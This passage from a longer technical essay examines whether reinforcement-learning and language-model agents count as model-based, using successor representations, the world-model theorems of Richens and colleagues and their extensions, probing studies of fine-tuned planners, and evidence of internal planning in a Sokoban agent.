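The successor-representation agent passes the empty-room test. It visits room A, finds nothing there and changes R(A) from 10 to 0. At the hub it multiplies the same visit counts by the new rewards, gets 0 for Left and 4 for Right, and goes Right on its first attempt.

An experimenter now restores room A's reward to 10 and changes the corridors instead, so that corridor 1 leads to room B and corridor 2 leads to room A. The experimenter then puts each agent in corridor 1, lets it walk to the end, does the same in corridor 2, and returns it to the hub.

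The agent with the one-step model has corrected two items in its list. It now predicts that Left leads through corridor 1 to room B, worth 4, and that Right leads through corridor 2 to room A, worth 10, so it goes Right. The successor-representation agent has corrected its predictions for the two corridors but not for the hub, because the hub's predictions are separate entries and the agent took no step from the hub during the test. Its row for Left still has a 1 under room A, so it calculates 10 for Left, goes Left and ends up in room B. The Q-learning agent makes the same mistake because its hub entries are still 10 for Left and 4 for Right.

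| What the agent stores | Room A becomes empty | The corridors swap |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | Fails: goes Left and gets 0 | Fails: goes Left and gets 4 |
| Successor representation and rewards | Passes: goes Right and gets 4 | Fails: goes Left and gets 4 |
| One-step model and rewards | Passes: goes Right and gets 4 | Passes: goes Right and gets 10 |

Even with a learning rate of 1, one trip to Left does not fully correct the estimates of the two agents that failed the swap. Each agent then correctly rates Left at 4, but still rates Right at 4 from before the change. They learn that Right now yields 10 only if they happen to try it.

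The successor representation can also fail when only a reward changes. Suppose corridor 2, in its original position, has a side door to a cupboard with a reward of 1. The agent's policy was to walk past the cupboard to room B. Then the experimenter puts a reward of 20 in the cupboard and shows it to the agent. The hub's row for Right predicts no visits to the cupboard, because the old policy never went there. Right therefore still looks worth 4, and the agent goes Left. An agent that plans with a one-step model would go Right and through the side door.

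### Between model-free and model-based

Researchers place the successor representation between model-free and model-based methods because choosing with it takes little computation, as with stored values, yet it adapts to many changes of reward, as a model does. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) describe model-based methods as chaining together one-step predictions at the moment of choice. The successor representation stores the result of this chaining, so the agent only has to look up a row and multiply it by the rewards. *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019) uses the word "precompiled" for this, treating the successor representation as a model that the agent has worked out in advance for one policy.

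The mathematics supports the comparison. Let T be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the agent's policy. Carvalho and colleagues give

M = T (I − γT)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. If γ = 0, only the next step counts and M is simply T, so the successor representation is then a one-step model. As γ rises, each entry mixes in visits from further ahead. Someone with an exact table could reverse the calculation, since T = M (I + γM)⁻¹, but the agent's own procedure never does. After the corridor swap the reversal would not even work, because the corrected rows for the corridors would contradict the old rows for the hub.

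Human behaviour is another reason for interest in the middle ground. Carvalho and colleagues review experiments in which people learned two routes to rewards and then saw either the rewards or the connections change. People adjusted to both kinds of change, but did significantly better when the rewards had changed. With only a one-step model, they would have adjusted equally well to both, and with only a successor representation, they would not have adjusted to the new connections. The experimenters therefore proposed that people use a mixture of the two.

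The competing definitions classify an agent with a successor representation and γ above 0 differently. It is not model-based under the explicit-model definition, because no part of it returns the next state. Under the memory test of Strehl and colleagues, it is not model-free, because its table M(s, a, x) has S²A entries, as many as a full transition table. It is clearly model-based under the predictive-representation definition.

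### What pretraining teaches the example agent to predict

The example agent has no table of visits, but in pretraining it learned to predict text in which outcomes follow actions, such as command logs and dialogues. To predict the output or reply more accurately, it had to learn what tends to follow the action. Zhu notes that the same training can also teach a network to infer an action from its result, for instance when a text describes a change before the edit that caused it.

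These predictions share a weakness with the successor representation, which describes what follows under one policy. The logs record what followed when people chose the commands, and may omit their reasons for choosing them. If engineers usually deploy a program only after checking it, but the log omits the checks, deployment will look safer than it is. A network trained on such logs could be badly wrong about what happens when an agent deploys unchecked code.

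Text prediction does give the network something that a successor representation lacks. A developer can write any command into the context, including one that the agent would not normally choose, and have the network generate a reply. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) sets this out formally. The true probability of an observation o comes from the environment's hidden next state and from what that state reveals. According to the paper, earlier work usually approximates this probability by querying the language model itself with a fixed description of the state:

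p(o | s, a) ≈ π(o | c(s), a)

The hidden state s might be an entire file system, and c(s) is the part or description of it that fits into the prompt. The approximation can fail even if the network has learned the relevant rules perfectly, because the prompt may omit the file that determines what the command will do.

### What reinforcement learning leaves out

In *ReToolSQL* (2026), the policy-gradient update trains an agent to query databases but does not train it to predict the tools' replies. A list called a mask marks each token in the record of an attempt with a 1 if the agent wrote it or a 0 if a tool returned it. The training program calculates the loss, the quantity that training reduces, only over tokens marked 1. The agent can still read the replies and base later queries on them.

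Other training papers treat this as standard practice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, tells developers never to train on tokens the model did not write, and to check the mask automatically. *Selective Rollout* (2026) warns that without the mask, unexpected output from the environment can cause large spikes in update size.

The policy-gradient formula multiplies each token's gradient by G − b, which is negative after a failed attempt. Without the mask, a failure would make the network less likely to predict the error message that the tool actually returned, and a success would make the returned output more likely. The network would learn which outputs accompany success rather than which outputs follow from a command.

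Training on the agent's own tokens could still change its predictions indirectly, because the same weights produce both. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues at Microsoft Research measured this in *ECHO* (2026), using small open models trained to work in a computer terminal. To test how well a network predicted the terminal's output, they took 2,168 records of a stronger model's work and averaged −log p over the output tokens, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on held-out tasks from 34% to 55% but barely changed this prediction score.

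On this evidence, the example agent is model-based under the predictive-representation definition, mainly because of its pretraining. Reinforcement learning seems to add little to its predictions without erasing them, although the results might differ with larger models or longer training. The agent is not model-based under the explicit-model definition, but the result under the predictive-representation definition supports the commenter who described OpenAI's move to language models as a move to model-based reinforcement learning.

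### One network as policy, reward function and transition function

In *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that a pretrained language model is at once a policy, a reward function and a transition function. In their formal setting, each token is an action, and the network is the policy that chooses it. The network also supplies the reward, R(s, a) = log π(a | s), so tokens with higher probability earn higher rewards. It serves as the transition function by adding the chosen token to the text, which produces the next state.

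The claim about transitions is much weaker than it sounds, because the transition function is the same exact but nearly empty token-level rule discussed under the explicit-model definition. It contains no information about what a test suite or a website will do. Xu and colleagues also call a pretrained model an environment simulator because it has learned from a huge amount of web text. But their experiments concern a fine-tuning method designed to make a model's answers reflect the spread of people's preferences instead of always matching the majority's favourite. The toy example that motivates the method has one prompt and a single-token response, either −1 or 1.

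The three-part description becomes informative once the text includes tool replies, because where a reply belongs, the network predicts how the environment will respond, and that prediction can be right or wrong. The reward differs from the other two parts because, in the example agent's training, it comes from the test suite rather than the network's own probabilities.

### Adding outcome prediction to agent training

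Several methods from 2026 train the agent on the replies that the mask normally excludes. ECHO keeps the GRPO loss for the agent's own tokens and adds an ordinary prediction loss for the terminal output:

L = L(GRPO) + λ L(prediction)

The prediction term does not depend on reward, so the network learns to predict what the terminal returned whether the attempt succeeded or failed. This helps because often fewer than 15% of attempts with Qwen3-8B succeeded, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails. The term adds little computation, since the network already calculates probabilities for the output tokens during ordinary training.

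Shrivastava and colleagues found much better prediction with this term. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average error on held-out tasks from the training collection fell from 0.24 to 0.07, so the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 79% to 93%. On a set of tasks from other sources, it rose only from about 68% to 73%. These figures overstate how well the network predicts consequences, because it sees all the earlier tokens of a reply before it predicts the next one, and completing an error message that has already begun is easier than predicting the error.

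ECHO also improved task success. On TerminalBench-2.0, a public set of difficult terminal tasks, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 5.17% with GRPO alone and 10.79% with ECHO. The gain was much smaller for a model first trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations, which went from 7.64% to 7.87%. When the weight λ was set to 0.2, four times the chosen value, training could collapse into attempts whose terminal output was easy to predict but useless for the task.

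Much terminal output, such as process numbers and the time of day, is not worth predicting. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) therefore replaces the usual loss, −log p, with 1 − p. For a token with probability 0.001, this makes the gradient at the network's output about a thousand times smaller, so random fragments have little influence on training. The method also drops tokens that the network already predicts confidently. *Model What Matters* (2026) instead uses the agent's later responses to decide which parts of an observation to train on. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) has the network reason about an action and write out the next state, then bases the reward on a comparison with the actual next state.

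Agents trained in these ways meet the predictive-representation definition more clearly than the example agent does, because their developers trained them to predict the consequences of their own actions in the environments where they work. They can still choose each command without generating a forecast. Shrivastava and colleagues expect ECHO to help mainly by improving the network's internal representations, and a higher success rate is consistent with that explanation.

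### Looking for world models inside fine-tuned planners

Another way to find out what a network has learned is to examine its activations. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) did this in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* with versions of Gemma 2, an open language model with 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it by ordinary text prediction, without reinforcement learning, on legal plans for two planning problems. In Blocksworld, an arm stacks three to five blocks, and in Logistics, an aeroplane carries packages between cities. For half of the versions, the training text contained only the goal, the starting state and the moves. For the other half, it also described the state after each move.

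For each test problem, the researchers stopped at a random point in the network's own plan and appended every possible next move, legal or illegal. They recorded the activations at the tokens of that move and trained linear probes on them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can succeed only if they already contain the information in an accessible form. The researchers scored the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses. Accuracy would have been misleading because illegal moves often made up more than 90% of the cases.

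By the middle layers, the probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones almost perfectly. They were less consistent on individual facts about the state that the move produced, for which the researchers report results from versions trained without state descriptions. In Blocksworld, the probes decoded perfectly whether the arm was empty and did well on most other facts, but did poorly on which block was on top of which. In Logistics, they did worst on where each package was. Emami and colleagues conclude that the networks had recovered the world model only partially.

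The perfect score for the empty arm is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe could get the answer from the name of the latest move. In Blocksworld, the arm is always empty after a legal move that puts down or stacks a block, and always full after one that picks up or unstacks a block. The probes did badly at predicting which block is on which, which requires the network to keep track of earlier moves. Emami and colleagues suggest that the balance of examples may also explain the pattern, because the arm is empty about half the time, whereas any particular pair of blocks is rarely stacked together, which makes a high F1 score harder to reach. The good results for legality are more persuasive, because whether a move is legal depends on the current arrangement of the blocks, not just the move's name.

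The researchers also checked how often the same networks' output probabilities ranked every legal next move above every illegal one. Among the Blocksworld versions without state descriptions, networks trained on random legal moves did this in 80% of test plans. Those trained on optimal plans did so in only 9%, even though they reached the goal every time. They may still have been able to recognize legal moves, since the probes worked on them too. A network trained on optimal plans learns to give almost no probability to a legal but pointless move, so this measure partly reflects its policy.

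### Present states and unused predictions

One objection to evidence of this kind is that an agent can represent its present state without predicting the next one. For example, it can represent that it is at the hub without having learned where Left leads. Some of the disagreement comes from how terms are defined. Zhu defines a world model as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, so tracking the present state would qualify. It would not be enough under the predictive-representation definition, which refers to future states.

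The objection holds for the probes for legal moves, which show what the network represents about the present. It has less force against the probes for facts such as whether a block is clear. When these facts were probed, the text gave the starting arrangement and a list of moves, but not the resulting arrangement. If that arrangement is readable from the activations, the network must have computed at least some effects of the moves. Since the researchers also appended moves that the network had not chosen, the probes that succeeded give some evidence of one-step prediction. But they read the activations only after a move was in the text, so they cannot show whether the network had represented the result while it was still choosing. For the example agent, the direct measurements of how well such networks predict tool output are better evidence that it qualifies.

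A network may also contain a decodable prediction and make no use of it. It still counts as model-based under the predictive-representation definition, because an agent with a perfect list of corridors qualifies even if it never consults the list. But this limits what we can infer from the label about how the agent chooses its actions. Emami and colleagues gave the Blocksworld networks problems with six blocks, more than they had trained on. The networks trained on random moves produced entirely legal plans 72% of the time, but none of their plans reached the goal. These networks had evidently learned a good deal about which moves were possible, but could not use it to reach a chosen arrangement.

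Better prediction does not automatically produce better choices either. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) argues that a standard prediction target includes whatever the agent observes next, relevant or not. Training on targets built around the agent's current decision raised success rates by up to 6.3 percentage points over training on the next observation. This result does not show whether the agent uses its predictions when it acts. Testing this would require altering the prediction inside the network and checking whether the chosen action changed with it, which Emami and colleagues did not attempt.

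## Whether general competence proves that an agent contains a world model

Probing a network's activations is slow, and each new network needs a new study. A theorem that inferred a world model from competence alone would apply to any competent agent, however it was built. The idea goes back at least to 1970, when Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which is usually taken to mean that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem shows much less. Under strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, and that policy might take the same action in every state. The paper's own theorem shows how to estimate the environment's transition probabilities from an agent's success at many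 different goals.

### The premises

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities do not change over time, the agent can always see which state it is in, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The two-room world meets these conditions if each room has a door back to the hub.

The agent receives goals instead of rewards. The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal lists several of these in order, and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals on the list. "Eventually reach room A" counts as one sub-goal even if it takes a thousand steps. A composite goal offers alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations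 or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent is a deterministic policy that takes the goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its failure rate δ compares it with the best possible policy. For every goal of depth n or less,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best policy succeeds)

If the best policy reaches a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must reach it at least 54% of the time. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent was trained or how it works inside.

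### The error bound

Theorem 1 states that for n greater than 1, such a policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P = P(s′ | s, a), with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error bound with goals of depth up to 11 is √(0.5 / (10 × 0.9)), or about 0.24, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. At depth 101, the bound falls to about 0.07. A worse agent, with δ = 0.9, can reach the same bound, but this requires goals of depth 901.

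The bound is weak for rare events. If P = 0.01, the guaranteed error at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than P. An agent can meet the premises at that level without learning that the event ever happens.

### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof works by giving the agent bets. Suppose the door on the left of the hub sticks, so going Left gets the agent into corridor 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it at the hub. The agent must try the door five times, returning to the hub after each success. Before it starts, it makes one extra move to place its bet. If that move is Left, it must get through the door at most k times, and if it is Right, more than k times.

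| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | Right |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Right |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.84 | Right |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.53 | Right |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.17 | Left |

An optimal agent switches from Right to Left at k = 4. The algorithm that Richens and colleagues derive subtracts one half from k and divides by the number of attempts, which gives 3.5 / 5 = 0.7. This matches the true probability exactly only by luck, because five attempts can only produce estimates 0.2 apart. An agent with δ = 0.2 could already switch at k = 3, since 0.47 is more than 80% of 0.53, giving an estimate of 0.5. More attempts make the estimate finer, but N attempts need a goal of depth 2N + 1, which is why depth appears in the bound.

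Repeating this for every transition recovers the whole transition function from the agent's first moves alone. The proof therefore requires competence only at a modest set of bets about each transition, not at every goal of depth n.

The method fails for goals that the agent must achieve with its next step. Theorem 2 shows that the policy of an agent that is optimal for all such goals puts no limit on any transition probability. If the agent goes Left when told to be in corridor 1 at the next step, we learn that Left is at least as likely as Right to lead there. But the two probabilities could be 1 and 0, or 0.3 and 0.3. In an environment where all actions have the same effects, every policy is optimal for one-step goals, so no policy can rule that environment out.

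Richens and colleagues also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents trained on 10,000 steps of experience, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 to 0.031 as the maximum goal depth rose from 10 to 200, and deeper goals brought no further improvement. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the premises, yet the estimates were fairly accurate on average. However, these agents were built to be model-based. Each one estimated a transition function from its experience and planned with it, though the algorithm had access only to the resulting choices. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model known to be there, but not what it would find in a network trained by a policy-gradient method.

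### What "contains" means

*General agents need world models* appeared at a 2025 conference, and its latest version replaces "need" with "contain" in the title. The theorem shows that someone who can query the policy could calculate the transition probabilities from its outputs. It doesn't follow that the agent stores those probabilities separately or uses them.

A developer could take an agent with a perfect one-step model, calculate its best action for every goal and history it will face, write the results in a table, and delete the model. The agent would then look up its actions. Because it would make the same choices as before, the theorem would still apply, and the algorithm would still return 0.7 for the sticking door. But the number 0.7 would appear nowhere in the table, and the agent would predict nothing when it acts. It would be in the same position as a Dyna agent whose developers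 have stopped training and deleted its transitions. It would not be model-based under the explicit-model definition, but it would be under the predictive-representation definition, provided that "encodes" covers information that is spread over many entries and takes an algorithm to extract.

One reply is that nobody could build such a table, because the number of composite goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Any agent that fits in a computer has to compress the table, and a transition model combined with a planning procedure is a very compact way to do so. This is a good reason to expect a capable agent to contain a model, but it relies on memory limits that are not part of the theorem. An agent could also compress the bets without any planning, by storing, for each transition, only the value of k at which to switch. That list would effectively be a transition function, but the agent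 might still never use it to find its way from one room to another.

Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They write that the theorem proves that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. They also distinguish the environment's true dynamics, which the algorithm estimates, from whatever picture of the environment the agent uses to produce its actions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it objects that including a world model in the definition of reasoning confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs.

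Competence at one task is much weaker evidence of a world model than competence at many. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates how much someone who knows nothing about an environment learns about it from being told the optimal policy for one task. With n states and m actions, the amount is n log m bits, because the optimal policy picks one of m actions in each of n states. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A transition function of that size has 1,900 independent probabilities, so 46 bits leave it almost entirely undetermined. The strength of Theorem 1 comes from the variety of goals, and we can't assume that an agent that excels at one task contains a full model of its environment.

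### Whether there is a model-free path to general agents

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". They are answering the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from perception and action without internal representations.

Given its premises, the theorem rules out a model-free general agent if "model-free" means that the agent has learned nothing from which anyone could work out the effects of its actions. The theorem is compatible with model-free training, because the proof holds for any training method. If a policy-gradient method produced a sufficiently general agent, that agent would have a recoverable world model. The theorem also allows for an agent that acts without consulting a model, as the table of precomputed actions shows.

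This matters for the practical advice people take from the result. Richens and colleagues argue that since learning a model is unavoidable, developers lose a main reason for preferring model-free approaches and have more reason to build explicit models. One could equally conclude that developers needn't build explicit models, because ordinary training will produce a model anyway. The theorem supports neither conclusion over the other, so the case for explicit models depends on other advantages the paper mentions, such as learning from less data and being easier to interpret.

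*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and calls world modelling a crucial missing piece in current research, which it says has concentrated on policies. It tries two remedies: a separate language model that simulates the environment, and a single network that both acts and predicts. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other, since both would satisfy its conclusion. It also gives no reason to think that an agent lacks a world model just because its developers worked only on the policy.

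### Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes a deterministic agent that sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but with a trade-off.

If an agent may choose at random, its choices must reveal something only if its failure rate is below one half. With a failure rate of one half or more, it could flip a coin for every bet. Exactly one side of each bet comes true, so it would win half the time, which is at least half as often as the best policy, and its choices would reveal nothing. Below that limit, the estimate still improves with depth, but more slowly.

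The extension to hidden states seems implausibly strong, because it holds even where every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that an agent can win the bets by wandering at random. It will eventually reach the right state and take the right action there without noticing, and these attempts will accumulate. Only the first move takes skill, because the agent has to know the transition probability to choose it. The result also depends on defining the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent in such an environment could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities.

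Cifuentes also finds simpler bets that work for deterministic agents, in which the agent chooses between r successes in a row and s failures in a row. With the sticking door, an optimal agent prefers three successes in a row (probability 0.34) to one failure (0.30), but prefers one failure to four successes in a row (0.24). Those two choices place the probability of success between 0.68 and 0.72.

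Another generalization uses average rather than worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible result. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that an agent with low average regret on a suitable set of bets must distinguish, in its memory, between histories that lead to different predictions about what it will observe. An outsider can recover the agent's full predictive state using a family called threshold bets, but not, in general, using another called fair bets.

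### Competence in pieces

Some agents cannot meet the premise of a single failure rate for all goals at every depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *World Models in Pieces* for any suboptimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the goal. For any failure rate below 1, such a policy exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

The proof takes a goal at which the agent falls short and demands it again and again, with a return to the starting state in between. If the agent does 5% worse than the best policy on the original goal, it does at least 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, worse on fourteen repetitions. After 45 repetitions it has less than a tenth of the best policy's chance. (The argument assumes that the agent is no better at the goal when it forms part of a longer one.)

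This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which assumes a failure rate only for goals up to some fixed depth. But it undercuts Richens and colleagues' remark about their bound that even a very unreliable agent must have an arbitrarily accurate model if it can pursue deep enough goals. That remark holds only if δ stays constant as n grows. If the agent's relative success shrinks by a constant factor with each repetition, then 1 − δ eventually falls faster than n rises, and the guarantee gets worse with depth.

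Lu and colleagues therefore seek guarantees for one transition at a time. Their bets set exactly r successes against exactly r + 1, and involve only the transition in question. If the agent's failure rate on the N-attempt bets about that transition is at most δ, with δ below one half, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

The table compares the three guarantees for P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1.

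| Result | Agents and transitions covered | 5 attempts (depth 11) | 50 attempts (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Deterministic agents, all transitions | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Cifuentes | Agents that may choose at random, all transitions | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Lu and colleagues | Deterministic agents, certified transitions only | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The bound of 0.59 is uninformative, because no estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be off by more than 0.5. The bound from Lu and colleagues is the tightest of the three here, but it never falls below about 0.03, however many attempts the agent makes. After a few hundred attempts, the bound from Richens and colleagues is smaller.

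A bigger drawback is that the certification procedure takes the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, as an input and checks whether it lies in the range that the agent's choices imply. An auditor can therefore use the method to audit an agent in a simulator with known rules, but not to discover how an unfamiliar environment works by questioning an agent. Lu and colleagues prove that some outside check is needed, because where an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent.

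They illustrate the difference in a maze with 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. As in the earlier experiment, the agent planned over an explicit model, and this model had gaps.

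### Whether the example agent meets the premises

The example agent fits one premise very well, because it takes its goal as a plain-language instruction, which lets one policy cover a very wide range of goals. It fits the other premises less well.

The bets require the agent to return to earlier states many times. If the state is the whole text so far, the agent can never do this, because the text only grows. It makes more sense to treat the files, programs and websites that its tools act on as the environment. Even then, some actions are irreversible, such as sending an email, and live websites change over time. The agent also sees only what its tools return, and it usually picks its tokens at random from the network's probabilities. Cifuentes's version of the theorem, with its limit of one half on the failure rate, is the relevant one for these last two departures from the original theorem's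 assumptions.

A less obvious mismatch is that the theorem's bets depend only on what the agent knows at the outset. Suppose a program has a test that passes only some of the time. Such a bet would require the agent to commit, with its first command, to more or fewer than 25 passes in 50 runs. A sensible engineer or a well-trained agent would run the test a few times first, but the bet doesn't allow it. Much of a tool-using agent's skill lies in reading files, running commands and reacting to errors, so it can succeed at a long task in an unfamiliar code base without starting with a model of that code base in its weights.

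In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents of this sort, which aren't told which environment they are in and have to find out as they go. In the corridor swap, for example, suppose each run begins with a forced walk down corridor 1, which leads to room A in one version of the world and room B in the other, and the agent then returns to the hub. To reach room A, it must go Left in the first version and Right in the second, although the hub looks the same in both. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both versions must have different memory contents at the hub in the two versions. A single bit recording whether the corridors are swapped would be enough, which is far less than a transition model.

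The second theorem does show that transition probabilities can be recovered from memory, but it requires the stronger premise that the memory is sufficient to predict the value of every action for a set of auxiliary goals that test what happens at the next step. Those values are averages over the possible next states, a fact the successor representation also relies on. An agent that can predict them for a rich enough set of goals therefore already has most of the information in the transition probabilities.

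For the example agent, the context window is a large part of this memory. A world model in the theorem's sense could therefore be partly in the weights and partly in the notes and tool replies from the current task. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) similarly describes current agents as having partial world models that are hard to inspect and update because they are scattered across weights, prompts, databases, tools and control software.

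Evidence about long tasks supports the competence premise only loosely. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. That horizon has grown exponentially on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. But it doesn't measure depth, the number of sub-goals, and a day-long task might contain a handful of them or several hundred. The horizon is also an average over tasks, while Theorem 1 requires a limit on failures for every bet. If a perfect agent would always succeed at tasks as long as the model's horizon, the model's average failure rate on them is 0.5, the point at which Cifuentes's proof for randomized agents stops working. On shorter tasks the models succeed more often, so their average failure rate is below that threshold.

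Good average performance may be enough to show that an agent contains a world model, judging from the agents that Richens and colleagues tested and from the theorem in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. But Lu and colleagues cite analyses in which most of language-model agents' failures on complex tasks come from a few critical steps. In web tasks, their examples of steps that can be critical are logging in, choosing the right version of a product and submitting an order. An agent could therefore have an accurate model of nearly everything it does on a website but a poor model of the checkout page.

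The example agent therefore does not meet the premises, and its competence doesn't prove that it contains a world model of its whole environment. The theorems do suggest that when such an agent reliably achieves many different goals that depend on the same few transitions, and must choose before it can check what will happen, its choices probably carry enough information to reconstruct those transitions. That would be another reason to call it model-based under the predictive-representation definition, alongside direct measurements of how well such networks predict tool output. It would not affect whether the agent qualifies under the explicit-model definition, because we can't tell from its choices alone whether it looked ahead to make them.

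## Model-based as planning of any kind

Under the planning definition, an agent is model-based if it chooses actions by forming plans and evaluating their predicted consequences, by any mechanism. The predictions could come from a search program, a network's activations, or a paragraph of written reasoning. The definition concerns what happens while the agent makes a decision, and probes and competence theorems alone can't establish that.

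### Three conditions

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, put the definition in a form that researchers can test. They take a plan to be a sequence of possible future actions. On their account, an agent plans if

- it forms plans,
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
- the plans influence what it does.

Researchers in reinforcement learning had usually defined decision-time planning as consulting an explicit world model to find the action with the best long-run results. Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent without such a model can learn to plan, which that definition rules out before any agent is examined. They therefore still required the agent to predict consequences, but not with an explicit world model. They note that this is close to what other fields mean by planning. Classical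 AI treats it as a search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and neuroscientists have defined it as choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

In the two-room world, the agent with a list of what leads to what meets all three conditions. At the hub it follows each route to its end, compares 10 with 4, and goes Left because of that comparison. Dyna-Q doesn't qualify, because at the hub it only looks up two stored values, and Bush and colleagues deliberately exclude background planning. The successor representation is harder to classify, but it seems better to say that this agent predicts without planning. It predicts which places it will visit after going Left or Right, and its choice depends on those predictions. But it never puts together a sequence of actions. It assumes it will carry on as usual after the first step, which is why it missed the reward of 20 behind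 the side door.

AlphaZero's network is harder to classify when it plays without its search program, because it might have learned to look ahead internally. Someone has to examine the network to find out. Bush and colleagues cite Jenner and colleagues (2024), who found evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network.

### A model-free agent that plans

Bush and colleagues tested their conditions on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. It can push a box but not pull one, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable.

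Their agent uses the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a design that Guez and colleagues published in 2019. It has no explicit transition model, and its training is model-free: the rewards the agent collects are used to adjust a policy and a value estimate. Bush and colleagues trained it on 250 million transitions, or single steps of the game. Each of the network's three layers has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network updates these memories three times, largely by combining each square's numbers with those of its neighbours.

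Such agents were already known to behave like planners. They beat MuZero at Sokoban, and they solve more levels if they get extra time before moving. But a large enough collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues examined the agents' internal computations.

They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent will step onto it again and from which direction, and whether the agent will push a box off it and which way. Probes that read a 3-by-3 patch of the agent's memory reached F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.94 on the four push directions. Probes that read the same patch of the board reached only about 0.4, so the probes weren't simply computing the solution themselves.

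Together, the answers for all 64 squares look like a route map, with arrows that mostly connect boxes to targets. The researchers watched these maps develop from one of the network's internal updates to the next. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, much as in an algorithm called bidirectional search. In some levels, a short route that was blocked appeared first, and a longer one that worked then replaced it.

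The maps predicted the agent's later moves better when the researchers held it still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 more updates. The researchers also built 200 levels in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor. Pushing the box straight onto the target earns a reward but cuts the agent off from another box at the far end. The agent solved none of these levels without extra time and the vast majority with it.

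These results are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, and they are less direct than the evidence for the other two conditions. Bush and colleagues give examples of the rerouting but don't measure how often it happens, and they didn't isolate a signal that marks a route as bad. Still, the agent learned nothing new about the corridor levels while it stood still, so the extra computation must have improved its choice, and the improvement depended on where the moves would lead.

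The researchers altered the maps to test whether they influence behaviour. A probe scores an answer by multiplying a square's 32 numbers, g, by 32 corresponding weights, w, and adding the results. Adding w to g raises that score by w · w, which makes the square look as if it had that answer. In levels with a short route and a long one, the researchers marked the short route "never" and the start of the long route with the direction to follow. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally choose. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size.

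| Intervention | Weights used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect the agent's own path | Trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Redirect the agent's own path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Redirect a box | Trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Redirect a box | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

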